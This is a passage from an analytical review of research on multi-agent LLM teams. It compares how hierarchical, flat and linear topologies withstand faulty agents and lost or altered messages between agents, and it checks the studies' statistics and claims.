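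Several of the more elaborate teams did no better than a single attempt, which cost $0.08. Self-refinement and same-model review scored about the same, and debate scored 0.16 points lower at nearly twice the cost. The paper nevertheless recommends debate to readers who want the best quality for their money.

The merged designs did badly because the merging agent wrote too little. It received about 25,000 tokens of input but wrote only about 5,000, and left out whole sections. The low scores therefore don't show that working in parallel is a mistake. Giving the merging agent the scoring criteria raised the overall score from 3.75 to 4.33, almost level with debate. The three merging variants also account for most of the apparent effect of topology. The choice of variant explains 64 per cent of the variation in scores across all twelve variants, but only 14.5 per cent once the merging variants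 are removed.

The significance tests also warrant some caution, because most of the reported p-values seem to come from one evaluator, GPT-OSS. Kanamarlapudi and Praveen K write that their findings use the weighted score unless they state otherwise, but seven of the eight differences in their table of paired comparisons match the scores from GPT-OSS alone. The exception is the comparison of same-model with cross-model review.

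Forced revision had opposite effects in the two experiments. In Leiden the writer kept most of its text and softened it, while the design experiment prohibited such patching. Instructing the writer to start again may prevent the hedging that Agachan and colleagues observed. The scoring criteria could also explain the difference, since the Leiden judges had to mark down repetition and filler, whereas the design rubric mostly rewards thorough treatment of technical problems. A simple test would be to add the rewrite instruction to the Leiden manager's prompt.

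### Panels of model judges

Both experiments use several model judges to avoid depending on one. This helps less than it appears to, because different models often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the problem on pairs of responses with a known better answer. If ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors, then n judges provide about as much information as

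n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

judges whose errors are independent. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. For three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5), the correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4.

When a panel has a low n_eff, its models' agreement adds little to the verdict of any one of them, though the panel can still be accurate. The three leading models were right 92 per cent of the time on average, and their majority vote 93 per cent.

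*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a similar result on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, but they would have been right more than 99.9 per cent of the time if their errors had been independent.

These figures come from tasks with known answers, so they do not give the effective size of the Leiden panel. On that panel, the judges' score differences between paired reports had an average correlation of 0.29. The judges could have noticed the same real differences in quality, or they could have shared the same taste. Without an answer key, there is no way to tell which from the scores alone.

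Agachan and colleagues' Leiden analysis averages the judges' scores before comparing the 43 laptops, so it avoids the common mistake of counting the same evidence five times. When Hossain and colleagues treated every judge's vote as a separate observation, up to 28 per cent of their comparisons appeared significant but did not when they treated each pair of responses as one observation. The software-design panel has a different weakness, since two models from one company carry four fifths of the weight and no person scored any of the designs.

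*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) also relies entirely on model judges. Its researchers changed the judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 between series of experiments, so they warn against comparing scores across series. They name a human evaluation of 50 to 100 tasks as a priority. A sample of that size could detect a strong preference for one kind of team but not a slight one. If people really preferred the flat team's reports 54 per cent of the time, as in the small Leiden sample, researchers would need about 1,200 independent comparisons for an 80 per cent chance of a significant result.

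## Experiments that put a faulty agent in the team

Huang and colleagues made one agent in each team produce errors and measured how far the team's score fell. Teams they classed as hierarchical lost 5.5 points on average, flat teams 10.5 and linear teams 23.7. However, each class contains only two systems, and in one of the linear systems, allowing an agent to challenge another's work made more difference than the whole gap between the classes. The best structure also differs in experiments that place the faulty agent elsewhere in the network or have agents fail at random.

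### One faulty agent in six systems

Huang and colleagues tested MetaGPT and Self-collaboration as linear systems, Camel and SPP as flat ones, and MAD and AgentVerse as hierarchical ones. All six systems wrote code for the 164 HumanEval problems. All except Self-collaboration and SPP also solved 50 arithmetic problems with hidden traps, translated 100 sentences containing ambiguous words, and judged which of two chatbot answers was better in 80 cases. Scores on each task range from 0 to 100.

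The researchers produced faults in two ways. In the "rewritten role" method, a language model rewrites an agent's role description so that the agent does the same job but makes mistakes. In the "altered messages" method, the agent works normally, but a program changes part of what it writes before the other agents read it. By default, the program changes a fifth of the lines in every message.

Altering messages gives much better control over the fault than rewriting an agent's role. When the researchers rewrote GPT-3.5's role to ask for syntax errors in 20 per cent of its lines of code, it produced them in 1.6 per cent on average. When they asked for 40 per cent, the average was 9.5 per cent, and individual results ranged from 0 to 90 per cent.

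In the main experiment, only one agent was faulty at a time, and the others were not told about it. The table gives the average scores.

| Model and fault | Linear | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no fault | 55.6 | 54.4 | 53.0 |
| GPT-3.5, rewritten role | 38.2 | 43.9 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3.5, altered messages | 38.3 | 40.3 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o, no fault | 67.2 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o, rewritten role | 30.1 | 56.9 | 60.8 |
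| GPT-4o, altered messages | 44.1 | 60.5 | 64.0 |
| Average loss in points | 23.7 | 10.5 | 5.5 |

The three classes scored about the same without a fault, so a lower starting score does not explain why the hierarchical teams looked resilient. The classes also ranked in the same order for both models and both kinds of fault.

The paper's conclusion puts the hierarchical teams' losses at 12.1 and 9.2 per cent, which are the GPT-3.5 losses as a share of the score without a fault (6.43 ÷ 53.00 and 4.88 ÷ 53.00). The abstract gives 5.5 per cent, but this is an average in points over both models.

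GPT-4o teams lost 18.2 points on average when an agent's role was rewritten to make it faulty, compared with 11.4 for GPT-3.5 teams. Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 follows its faulty role less closely as the conversation gets longer, while GPT-4o keeps to it, so the GPT-4o teams had to cope with a more harmful agent. The larger loss therefore doesn't necessarily show that stronger models are worse at handling faults. The tests that altered messages instead allow a fairer comparison, because GPT-3.5 wrote the errors for both sets of teams. The average losses in those tests were nearly the same, at 12.1 points with GPT-3.5 and 11.3 with GPT-4o.

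Huang and colleagues also applied both methods to a single GPT-3.5 agent and concluded that all three kinds of team are more resilient than one agent. This is clearly true for rewritten roles, which lowered the single agent's score by 26.4 points. With altered messages, the linear teams lost more points than the single agent (17.4 against 16.3) but a slightly smaller share of their fault-free score (31 per cent against 34 per cent).

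### Why a judge might lose less than a vote

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' resilience to a higher-level agent that sees several answers to the same question. A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose three agents answer a question with two options, and each is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote is right when at least two of them are:

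0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, or 89.6 per cent.

If one agent is always wrong, the vote is right only when both other agents are right, which happens 0.8² = 64 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that a judge replaces the vote, and that whenever at least one of the three has given the right answer, the judge picks it 90 per cent of the time. The team is then right with probability

0.9 × (1 − 0.2³) = 0.893, or 89.3 per cent, without a fault, and

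0.9 × (1 − 0.2²) = 0.864, or 86.4 per cent, when one agent always errs.

A faulty agent lowers the vote's score by 25.6 points and the judge's by 2.9. Each wrong answer in a vote cancels a right one, while this judge can pick the right answer as long as it appears somewhere.

The result depends heavily on assuming that the judge is equally good however many agents are wrong. A judge that tends to follow the majority would lose more accuracy. With one faulty agent, the judge has to pick the right answer at least 67 per cent of the time to match the vote (0.64 ÷ 0.96). Without a fault, it has to do so 90.3 per cent of the time, so a team that rarely has faults may do better with a vote. A faulty agent also lowers the vote's accuracy less in a larger group. With five agents, one of which is always wrong, accuracy falls from 94.2 to 81.9 per cent.

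The judge also has to be reliable. If it picked a wrong answer whenever one was available, the team would be right only when all three agents were, which is 51.2 per cent of the time and worse than a vote with one faulty member. Assuming that agents err independently favours both arrangements, because agents that share a backbone model often make the same mistakes.

The calculation fits MAD fairly well, since its judge chooses between two debaters, but it fits the rest of the experiment poorly. In AgentVerse, one solver drafts an answer and others review it, so there aren't several independent answers to choose from. Neither of the flat systems takes a vote. The comparison of systems therefore doesn't show that judges are more resilient than votes, although the calculation gives a reason to expect that they would be when the judge is good.

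### Losses by task and type of error

A faulty agent lowered the teams' scores by 22.6 points on coding, 9.9 on arithmetic, 5.4 on judging chatbot answers and 4.7 on translation. Huang and colleagues attribute the larger losses on coding and arithmetic to the rigour those tasks require. The gap between coding and arithmetic is narrower in relative terms, because the teams solved far fewer of the arithmetic problems even without a fault. As a share of the fault-free score, the average loss was about 31 per cent on coding and 24 per cent on arithmetic.

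The small loss on translation may partly reflect the measure. Each translation is scored automatically on how close it is to a reference, and a sentence with one wrong word can still be close, whereas a program with one wrong line usually fails its tests.

Huang and colleagues list the coding scores of all six systems with GPT-3.5 when messages are altered to contain either semantic or syntactic errors. A semantic error leaves code that runs but does the wrong thing, such as a loop that starts at 1 instead of 0. A syntactic error breaks the rules of the programming language.

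| System | Class | Faulty agent | Agent that gives the final result | No fault | Semantic errors | Syntactic errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | Programmer | Tester | 50.0 | 26.8 | 29.3 |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | Programmer | Tester | 76.2 | 40.9 | 75.6 |
| Camel | Flat | Assistant | User | 62.2 | 29.3 | 42.7 |
| SPP | Flat | Programmer | AI assistant | 65.2 | 34.8 | 28.7 |
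| MAD | Hierarchical | Debater | Judge | 62.2 | 53.7 | 67.1 |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | Solver | Critic | 72.6 | 49.4 | 43.3 |

Semantic errors lowered performance by 25.6 points on average, and syntactic errors by 17.0. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to models having seen a great deal of correct code, which makes broken syntax stand out, while a semantic error looks much like correct code. This is plausible, but syntactic errors hurt SPP and AgentVerse more than semantic ones did.

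Self-collaboration lost less than one point to syntactic errors because its external compiler reports them automatically. This is partly why the linear systems lost slightly less to these errors than the hierarchical ones, about 11 points compared with 12. A tool that checks the code can evidently matter more than which agent reports to which.

The researchers also varied how often and how heavily they altered the messages. They conclude that the number of faulty messages matters more than the number of errors in each. When they altered a fifth of the messages, and a fifth of the lines in each, the average score was 60.6. Doubling the share of messages lowered it to 52.9, and doubling the share of lines had nearly the same effect, lowering it to 53.1. The effects differed clearly only when they tripled one of the shares, with a score of 47.5 for more messages and 53.8 for more lines.

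Three systems scored slightly higher with three fifths of the lines altered than with two fifths. One proposed explanation is that other agents notice a badly damaged message more easily and ask for a correction. But the gains were only about four to seven problems out of 164, so they could also be due to chance.

### Faults in agents that direct others

The main experiment always put the fault in an agent that did the work. In a smaller coding test, Huang and colleagues rewrote the roles of agents that give instructions. MetaGPT scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer. Camel scored 25.3 with a faulty instructing agent and 29.3 with a faulty assistant. Huang and colleagues conclude that faults in higher-level agents do more harm because workers tend to follow the instructions they receive.

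This evidence is rather weak. The differences are only seven or eight problems out of 164. The two scores for faulty workers are also identical to the scores for altered messages in the table above, although the paper describes this test as using rewritten roles. The comparison may therefore mix the two methods of producing faults.

A test with two faulty agents is more persuasive. AgentVerse solved eight of 50 arithmetic problems (16 per cent) with only the solver's role rewritten, seven (14 per cent) with the solver's and critic's roles rewritten, and one (2 per cent) with the solver's and planner's rewritten. When the messages were altered instead of the roles, the corresponding scores for two faulty agents were 14 and 12 per cent, a difference of one problem.

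These results limit what a designer can conclude from the main ranking. The researchers made one of MAD's debaters faulty but never its judge. As in the calculation above, a team with a judge may cope well with a faulty worker but badly with a faulty judge. The average loss of 5.5 points covers only faulty workers.

### Errors that improved the result

Altering messages raised a team's score in 10 of the 36 combinations of system, task and model, while rewriting roles raised it in only one.

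Huang and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that an obvious new error can prompt a second look at the whole answer. In one Camel run, the program for Fibonacci numbers already contained a mistake when the researchers' software added another. The second agent pointed out the added error, and the first agent rewrote the code and corrected both. The other explanation is that, in a debate, an error can break a deadlock between two agents that run on the same model and keep repeating the same answer.

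Both explanations are reasonable, but many of the gains could be noise. Eight of the ten gains were on translation or on judging chatbot answers, the tasks where faults had the least effect. The largest gain the researchers mention is 12.1 per cent, for MAD on the 80 chatbot comparisons. Each comparison is worth 1.25 points, and 12.1 is not a multiple of 1.25, so the gain is presumably relative. It could come from as few as four extra correct answers, such as a rise from 33 to 37.

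Longer discussions did not necessarily correct more errors. In Camel, conversations that ended in working code averaged 9.3 rounds without a fault and 8.9 with altered messages. Conversations that ended in failure grew from an average of 9.8 rounds to 11.6, so the agents spent the extra rounds on problems they did not solve.

### A reviewer and permission to challenge

Huang and colleagues tried two defences. The first, the Challenger, adds a passage to every agent's role description that allows the agent to challenge the messages it receives. The reasoning is that a tester running on the same model as the programmer often knows enough to spot a mistake but treats it as another agent's responsibility. The second, the Inspector, is an extra agent that reads every message between the others and corrects any errors it finds.

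They tested both on coding, with Self-collaboration and Camel. These are the scores for Self-collaboration:

| Fault | No defence | Permission to challenge | Added reviewer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Rewritten role | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Altered messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The abstract by Huang and colleagues states that the defences recovered up to 96.4 per cent of the errors. The figure is the share of the lost score that came back with both defences in place, for one system and one kind of fault:

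(75.0 − 43.3) ÷ (76.2 − 43.3) = 31.7 ÷ 32.9 = 0.964.

The same calculation gives 93 per cent for altered messages. Used alone, permission to challenge recovered 83 per cent of the loss from the rewritten role and 88 per cent of the loss from altered messages. The reviewer recovered 95 per cent of the first loss and 76 per cent of the second.

I think these are the most useful results in the paper for a designer, because the system, the task and the model stay the same. They also make the ranking of structures look less important. Self-collaboration lost only 4.2 points to altered messages when its agents were allowed to challenge one another, while MAD lost 8.5 points and AgentVerse 23.2 on the same task without such a defence. A chain whose agents may object can apparently be more resilient than a hierarchy whose agents have no such instruction.

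Permission to challenge messages may also change the topology, because an agent that uses it might send work back and so give the chain a return path. The reviewer has to read every message, which uses extra tokens. Huang and colleagues do not report how many, or compare the reviewer with a second programmer given the same number of tokens. They also assume that the reviewer works properly, but a faulty agent in that position could damage every message in the team.

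### How well the ranking holds up

With only two systems per class, the peculiarities of one system can decide the result. If structure had no effect, the two hierarchical systems would still be the most resilient pair among the six in 1 case out of 15. The agreement across models and kinds of fault doesn't help much, because every comparison uses the same six systems. The evidence outside coding is even weaker, because the linear score comes from MetaGPT alone and the flat score from Camel alone, and the researchers had to adapt the prompts for both.

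The coding scores show individual systems most clearly. With semantic errors, the linear systems lost an average of 29.3 points, the flat ones 31.7 and the hierarchical ones 15.9. The hierarchical systems still lost the least, but the order of flat and linear is reversed. About half of the hierarchical lead comes from MAD, which lost 8.5 points. AgentVerse lost 23.2, which is less than the average for either other class. MetaGPT lost the same number of points, but AgentVerse's loss was a smaller share of its score.

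MAD's classification as hierarchical is also debatable, even under the formal definitions. With MAD in the flat class, the flat systems lose 23.9 points on average, and AgentVerse, the only remaining hierarchical system, loses 23.2.

The position of the faulty agent also differs. A faulty programmer in MetaGPT spoils the only version of the code, while a faulty debater in MAD leaves a second attempt intact. A flat team could also have a second attempt.

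Some evidence does favour the hierarchies. When the researchers altered three fifths of the lines in every message, MAD lost 14.8 points and AgentVerse 34.8, while the other four systems lost between 43 and 58. AgentVerse therefore did better than the chains and flat systems under heavy faults, though it had only matched MetaGPT under milder ones.

Huang and colleagues also repeated parts of the experiment with other models. With Llama 3.1 70B and rewritten roles, the hierarchical systems lost 9.2 points, the flat ones 37.8 and the linear ones 61.9. With altered messages, the losses were 20.5, 40.2 and 35.1. On arithmetic with o1-mini, a small reasoning model, the hierarchical systems lost 18 and 4 points, while the linear ones lost as much as 64. The hierarchical systems lost the fewest points each time, but the order of the flat and linear systems varied.

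Huang and colleagues came closest to changing only the connections when they tested two teams of four agents on the arithmetic problems. In the star team, a leader coordinated three workers, and in the complete graph every agent exchanged answers with every other. The star solved 36 per cent of the problems without a fault, 30 per cent with a rewritten role and 28 per cent with altered messages. The complete graph solved 28, 20 and 16 per cent. Out of 50 problems, the star lost three with the rewritten role and four with altered messages, while the complete graph lost four and six, so their resilience differed by only one or two problems. Huang and colleagues do not specify whether the faulty agent was the leader or a worker.

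I think MAD is clearly more resilient to a faulty worker than the linear and flat systems tested, and AgentVerse probably is too when the fault is severe. Huang and colleagues conclude by recommending hierarchical teams in general, but supporting that recommendation would require testing many more systems per class or teams that differ only in structure.

### Where a false claim starts

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), first released in 2024 and cited by Huang and colleagues, studied how errors spread through different networks. Each team had six agents running on GPT-4o-mini, one of which argued for false answers. All six answered a question, then read their neighbours' answers and reasons and revised their own, for ten turns in all. The score is the average accuracy of the five normal agents. The agents didn't vote, and no agent decided for the group, so "star" and "tree" here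 describe only which agents were connected.

The questions were 153 true-or-false statements, 127 commonsense questions and 113 mathematics problems. The table shows how many points the normal agents lost between the first turn and the last. I calculated the fourth column, which is the share of messages that came from the faulty agent, averaged over the five normal agents.

| Network | Links | Position of the faulty agent | Share of messages from the faulty agent | Loss: true or false | Loss: commonsense | Loss: mathematics |
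|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | One end | 10% | 9.3 | −0.5 | 2.8 |
| Binary tree | 5 | Root | 17% | 18.8 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Cycle | 6 | All positions are alike | 20% | 15.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Star | 10 | Hub | 33% | 28.2 | 10.6 | 2.0 |
| Complete graph | 15 | All positions are alike | 20% | 13.7 | 5.4 | 1.2 |

The positions and the number of links follow from the centrality and efficiency scores that Yu and colleagues publish for each network. By those scores, the star's hub connects to all five other agents, which also form a ring, so the network has ten links rather than the five of a plain star.

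Yu and colleagues conclude that highly connected networks are more vulnerable to false claims. The star's results support this on two of the three question sets. However, the complete graph, which has the most connections, never did worst. It had the second-smallest loss on the true-or-false statements and the smallest on mathematics.

The position of the faulty agent could explain the results better. The chain and the tree have the same number of links, but the faulty agent had one neighbour at the end of the chain and two at the root of the tree, and the loss on true-or-false statements was twice as large in the tree. In both the star and the complete graph, the faulty agent could reach every other agent directly, but each normal agent heard from four other normal agents in the complete graph and only two in the star. The share of messages from the faulty agent accounts for the best and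 worst networks on the true-or-false statements, but not for the order of those in between.

A result in the 2024 version of *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues) also suggests that the faulty agent's position matters. One agent was at the far end of the chain from the faulty agent but next to it in the cycle, and its accuracy was about 10 points lower in the cycle. Separating the effect of position from that of connectivity would require running the same chain with the faulty agent in the middle, and the same star with it at an outer node.

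The star's poor result in *NetSafe*, where the hub was the faulty agent, is consistent with its good result in Huang and colleagues' arithmetic test, where a sound leader may have filtered out a faulty worker's errors.

The normal agents also influenced the faulty one. On the true-or-false statements, they partly persuaded it, so its accuracy rose by an average of 36 points in the second round and settled near 50 per cent. The networks therefore did not all face the same constant fault. False claims spread much more easily than prejudice. When the faulty agent defended stereotypes, the others still recognised them as biased more than 99 per cent of the time, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the models' safety training.

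Adding normal agents helped only a little. In the star topology, accuracy on the true-or-false statements peaked at 74.9 per cent with seven normal agents and fell to 71.1 with nine. Accuracy also fell as the number of faulty agents rose; on mathematics in the complete graph, it dropped from 89.4 per cent with none to 44.3 with five.

### Random failures and newer tests

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, found nearly the opposite for connectivity. In their teams, every agent has the same probability p of giving a random answer in each round. If F(p) is the team's accuracy at that error rate, they define its resilience as

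R = (1 ÷ F(0)) × ∫ F(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

R would be 0.5 for an agent whose accuracy falls linearly from its normal level to zero, and 1 for a team that keeps its full accuracy at every error rate. Unlike a single measured loss, R covers the whole range from rare to constant faults.

On a task that asks for a legal chess move, Zhou, Liu and colleagues compared 30 random networks and found that resilience generally rose with the number of agents and links. This conflicts with *NetSafe*, probably because the two studies used different kinds of fault. An agent that fails at random is usually right again in the next round, and random wrong moves seldom agree with each other, so each extra link mostly brings useful information. But an agent that keeps arguing for one false answer can influence more agents directly when it has more links.

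They also compared two networks with equal numbers of agents and links, and found the hierarchical one more resilient than the centralised one. Resilience rose significantly when GPT-4o improved each agent's prompt once. This agrees with the large effect that permission to challenge had in Self-collaboration.

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, tested a wider range of faults on three multi-agent architectures. The 15 types included contradictory instructions, lost memory, invented facts and messages that loop. Designs that let agents return to earlier work neutralised over 40 per cent of the faults that caused a linear workflow to collapse. This is evidence for letting agents return to earlier work, which a flat team can do as easily as a hierarchical one.

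Jia and colleagues also found that stronger models were not always more robust. They were better at overcoming errors through reasoning but more vulnerable to corrupted prompts, because they followed them more strictly. GPT-4o's large drop in performance when roles were rewritten fits this pattern.

Neither of these 2026 studies repeats Huang and colleagues' comparison of six systems with newer models. The original comparison and its extensions all used models from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the losses may be quite different today. The ranking also depends on the type of fault. When Zhou and colleagues damaged messages between agents in *When Messages Go Wrong*, their flat team kept far more of its performance than their hierarchical one.

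A suitable test system for a cleaner comparison may already exist. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) runs four topologies in one LangGraph codebase, changing only the connections and the pattern of repetition. It covers eight models and seven kinds of injected fault, along with normal runs, and has 102 traces per topology. It uses the traces to test how well software can diagnose a failure, not to measure how much performance each topology loses under faults. Scoring the finished work from the normal and faulty runs would show how resilient each topology is within the same framework.

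## Experiments that lose or alter messages between agents

Huang and colleagues made one agent in a team faulty and found that hierarchical teams were the most resilient. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou and colleagues instead damaged the messages between agents and got the opposite ranking. Under these faults, their flat team completed 53.0 per cent of its tasks, the sequential team 3.3 per cent and the hierarchical team 3.2 per cent. The two groups used the same labels for very different teams, which probably explains most of the conflict.

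### Three workflows and where the faults went

Zhou and colleagues built their teams in AutoGen. The sequential team is a chain of planner, worker, verifier and decision agent. The flat team adds a direct path that carries a copy of the worker's evidence to the decision agent. In the hierarchical team, a supervisor has one worker and receives its evidence by a single path.

The teams attempted 100 tasks in five domains: online shopping, website administration and a discussion forum (all from the WebArena benchmark), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and office work in a simulated company (TheAgentCompany). The backbone models were DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. The experiments totalled more than 29,000 runs, including follow-ups.

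A program intercepted messages at one of three points. The request is the instruction or tool call that starts the work, the observation is what a tool or website returns, and the handoff is the worker's finished evidence, sent to the verifier or supervisor. The researchers did not interfere with the opening message that gives the team its task, because losing it could stop the run from starting.

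The main experiment used six faults. One deleted the request, and the other five affected the handoff by dropping it, delaying it past its deadline, replacing it with an outdated message, altering its content, or removing parts of it. Each faulted run had a matching clean run with the same task, team, model and repetition number, in which messages passed through the same program unchanged.

Clean-conditional loss is the percentage of tasks solved in the clean run that the same team failed in the disturbed run. It was between 96.5 and 97.2 per cent for the sequential and hierarchical teams, and between 36.8 and 61.6 per cent for the flat team, depending on the model.

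### What the second path protects

Nearly all of the flat team's advantage came from faults at the handoff. The table shows its lead in success rate, in percentage points, over matched runs of the other two teams.

| Fault | Lead over sequential | Lead over hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff lost | 66.5 | 66.6 |
| Handoff altered | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| Request lost | difference of 0.5 or less | difference of 0.5 or less |
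| Observation lost | difference of 0.7 or less | difference of 0.7 or less |
| Observation altered | difference of 0.3 or less | difference of 0.3 or less |

This happens because the interception program damages only the copy that goes to the verifier, while the direct path carries the evidence as the worker wrote it. If the fault comes earlier, the worker has no good evidence to send by either path.

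A small calculation shows how much this limits the benefit. Suppose each path loses 10 per cent of its messages. With one path, the handoff fails 10 per cent of the time. With two independent paths it fails only when both do, which is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent. Now add a 10 per cent chance that the information is lost before it reaches the worker. Total failure is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 per cent with one path, and

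1 − 0.9 × 0.99 = 10.9 per cent with two.

A third path would lower this only to 10.1 per cent, and adding more could not bring it below the 10 per cent lost upstream.

The paths also have to fail independently. If both copies pass through the same server and are always lost together, the handoff still fails 10 per cent of the time. Conditions in Zhou and colleagues' main runs were more favourable to the flat team, because the faults never affected the direct path.

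The pooled success rates also depend on which faults were chosen. Five of the six hit the handoff, where the flat team does best. Weighting the table's five rows equally cuts its lead from 50 points to about 22. If most faults came early, a test would show hardly any difference between the teams.

The sequential team's collapse at the handoff also almost follows from the design. The evidence had only one route to the verifier, so when the program deleted the message, the verifier had nothing to verify.

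The website administration tasks are more informative. When an observation went missing, the sequential and hierarchical teams still solved between 35 and 76 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model. When the handoff went missing, they solved none, while the flat team solved 94 to 100 per cent. Zhou and colleagues checked the traces of 110 DeepSeek runs in which the sequential and hierarchical teams lost an observation. In 82 runs the team later received another table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs without a later table all failed. The agents were browsing in a loop, so they could look again after losing an observation and did not need a second path. They could not do this after losing the handoff, because browsing had ended by then.

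On the forum, software and office tasks, no team recovered from a lost request or observation. The researchers found no later step in those traces that could have fetched the information again.

### When a complete copy wasn't enough

The second path helped much more on some tasks than on others. When the handoff was lost, the flat team solved at least 93 per cent of the forum tasks with every model, but 43 to 100 per cent of the office tasks and 0 to 53 per cent of the shopping tasks, depending on the model.

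Oddly, whether altered or incomplete messages did more harm depended on the task. On the software repairs, the flat team failed 3.1 per cent of the time when the handoff was altered but every time when parts of it were missing, even though a complete copy had gone straight to the decision agent. In shopping, the failure rate was 99.6 per cent with altered messages and 53.0 per cent with incomplete ones.

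The scoring probably explains some of this. In tasks that depend on evidence, a run may count as a success only if the expected evidence supports the answer. In one forum run, the verifier accepted a message with three required fields missing, and the run counted as a failure even though the team's answer matched the expected one. This standard is reasonable for work that someone has to audit, but it makes the losses look larger than a count of wrong answers would. Zhou and colleagues do not say how many of the failures were right answers with inadequate support.

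### A different model or a different path

Zhou and colleagues also compared changing the topology with changing the model, using 1,408 faulted cases that all nine combinations of team and model had attempted. Switching to the flat team rescued between 19.3 and 27.0 per cent of the failures, while switching to another model rescued between 0.2 and 4.5 per cent, and these were mostly different cases.

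These results don't show that topology matters more than the model in general, because many of the faults removed information that the team needed, and a better model can't read a message that never arrived. The model mattered more when the information was still available. In the flat team, clean-conditional loss differed by 25 points between the best and worst models, while in the other two teams it hardly varied. The three model configurations also differed in their providers and serving software, so that gap may not come from the models alone.

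### Failures that give no warning

Among the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7 per cent were silent: nothing rejected the damaged message or stopped the run. The share depended heavily on the fault:

| Fault | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|
| Handoff with parts missing | 76.2% |
| Altered content | 26.3% |
| Outdated message | 10.0% |
| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Handoff lost or too late | 0% |

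A missing message tends to stop some part of the work, which people or software can notice, but an agent that receives an incomplete message carries on with it because it still looks like a message.

At first sight the flat team does badly here, since 51.6 per cent of its failures were silent, compared with about 18 per cent for the other teams. But it failed much less often, so the share has to be multiplied by the failure rate:

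| Team | Runs that failed | Silent share of failures | Silent failures as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 94.6% | 18.6% | 17.6% |
| Hierarchical | 94.7% | 18.1% | 17.1% |
| Flat | 32.1% | 51.6% | 16.6% |

The two percentages can be multiplied because they come from the same runs, those with complete detection records that could be matched across the three teams. The flat team's pooled success rate of 53.0 per cent implies a 47 per cent failure rate, but that rate covers a different set of runs, and using it would wrongly give 24 per cent. Zhou and colleagues report silent failures in 17.6 per cent of the sequential team's runs and 16.6 per cent of the flat team's, which agrees with the products in the table.

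The second path removed the visible failures but almost none of the silent ones. The failure rate was 62.5 percentage points lower in the flat team than in the sequential team, while the rate of silent failures was only one point lower. Altered and incomplete messages caused 94.8 per cent of the silent failures in the flat team.

For someone who receives the finished work, though, the absence of a warning is a better sign of a correct result from the flat team than from the sequential team. If successful runs also raise no alarm, then in 100 faulted runs the sequential team delivers about 23 results without a warning, of which 18 (77 per cent) are wrong, while the flat team delivers about 85, of which 17 (20 per cent) are wrong. These error rates apply only when every run contains a fault, and they would be far lower in ordinary use.

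### Why the ranking is reversed

Both rankings make sense if resilience depends on whether the deciding agent has a second source for the information it needs. This is an inference from the two studies, and neither tested it.

MAD was the most resilient of Huang and colleagues' systems on coding. Consistent with their explanation of the result, its judge can choose between two debaters' answers. Zhou and colleagues' supervisor has one worker and one return path, so it sees only one version of the worker's evidence, or none if the message is lost. Their flat team, by contrast, gives the deciding agent two sources, because the worker's evidence reaches it both directly and through the verifier.

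MAD's judge has another agent's attempt at the question, which should help if a debater is faulty or a message is lost, whereas the decision agent in the flat team has only another copy of the same evidence. If the worker were wrong, both copies would contain the error, and the flat team would probably do no better than a chain.

AgentVerse fits this explanation less well. Only one of its agents drafts the answer, yet it handled heavy faults better than the chains did, so something other than a second source must have helped it.

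Two other experiments give the idea some support. Jia and colleagues removed essential information from agents' output in MetaGPT and Camel. MetaGPT still solved over 90 per cent of the tasks it had solved without the fault, while Camel solved about 67 per cent. MetaGPT's agents share a pool of messages, where later agents could find the missing information. However, MetaGPT was writing short programs and Camel was shopping online, which may explain part of the gap. Still, when Huang and colleagues ran MetaGPT without broadcasting in a coding test, it was among the weaker systems.

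The pool was much less useful when the plan itself could not be carried out. MetaGPT then kept 44 per cent of its successes with DeepSeek-V3 and 56 per cent with GPT-5. This resembles the upstream loss in the calculation above, since every agent that consults the pool finds the same bad plan.

In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) replaced, deleted or shuffled words in agents' output before other agents read it. On difficult science questions, the score for a debate among equals fell from 66.5 to 41.4 per cent, and AgentVerse's fell from 62.5 to 28.0. The second-source explanation would predict the debate's smaller loss, because each agent in a debate reads several independent answers. The result also goes against a general preference for hierarchies. But AgentVerse's score under this fault had a standard deviation of 11 points over three trials, so the gap could shrink a good deal with more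 runs.

A simple, direct test of this explanation would give Zhou and colleagues' supervisor either a second return path or a second worker on the same task. If the explanation is right, the hierarchical team should become about as resilient to lost handoffs as the flat one. If the test made the worker faulty instead of losing handoffs, the flat team should lose its advantage, while the supervisor with two workers should keep some of its own. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that could help to repeat the test in other frameworks by dropping, delaying or shortening messages at a chosen point and marking the fault in the trace.

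### Resending, checking and replacing

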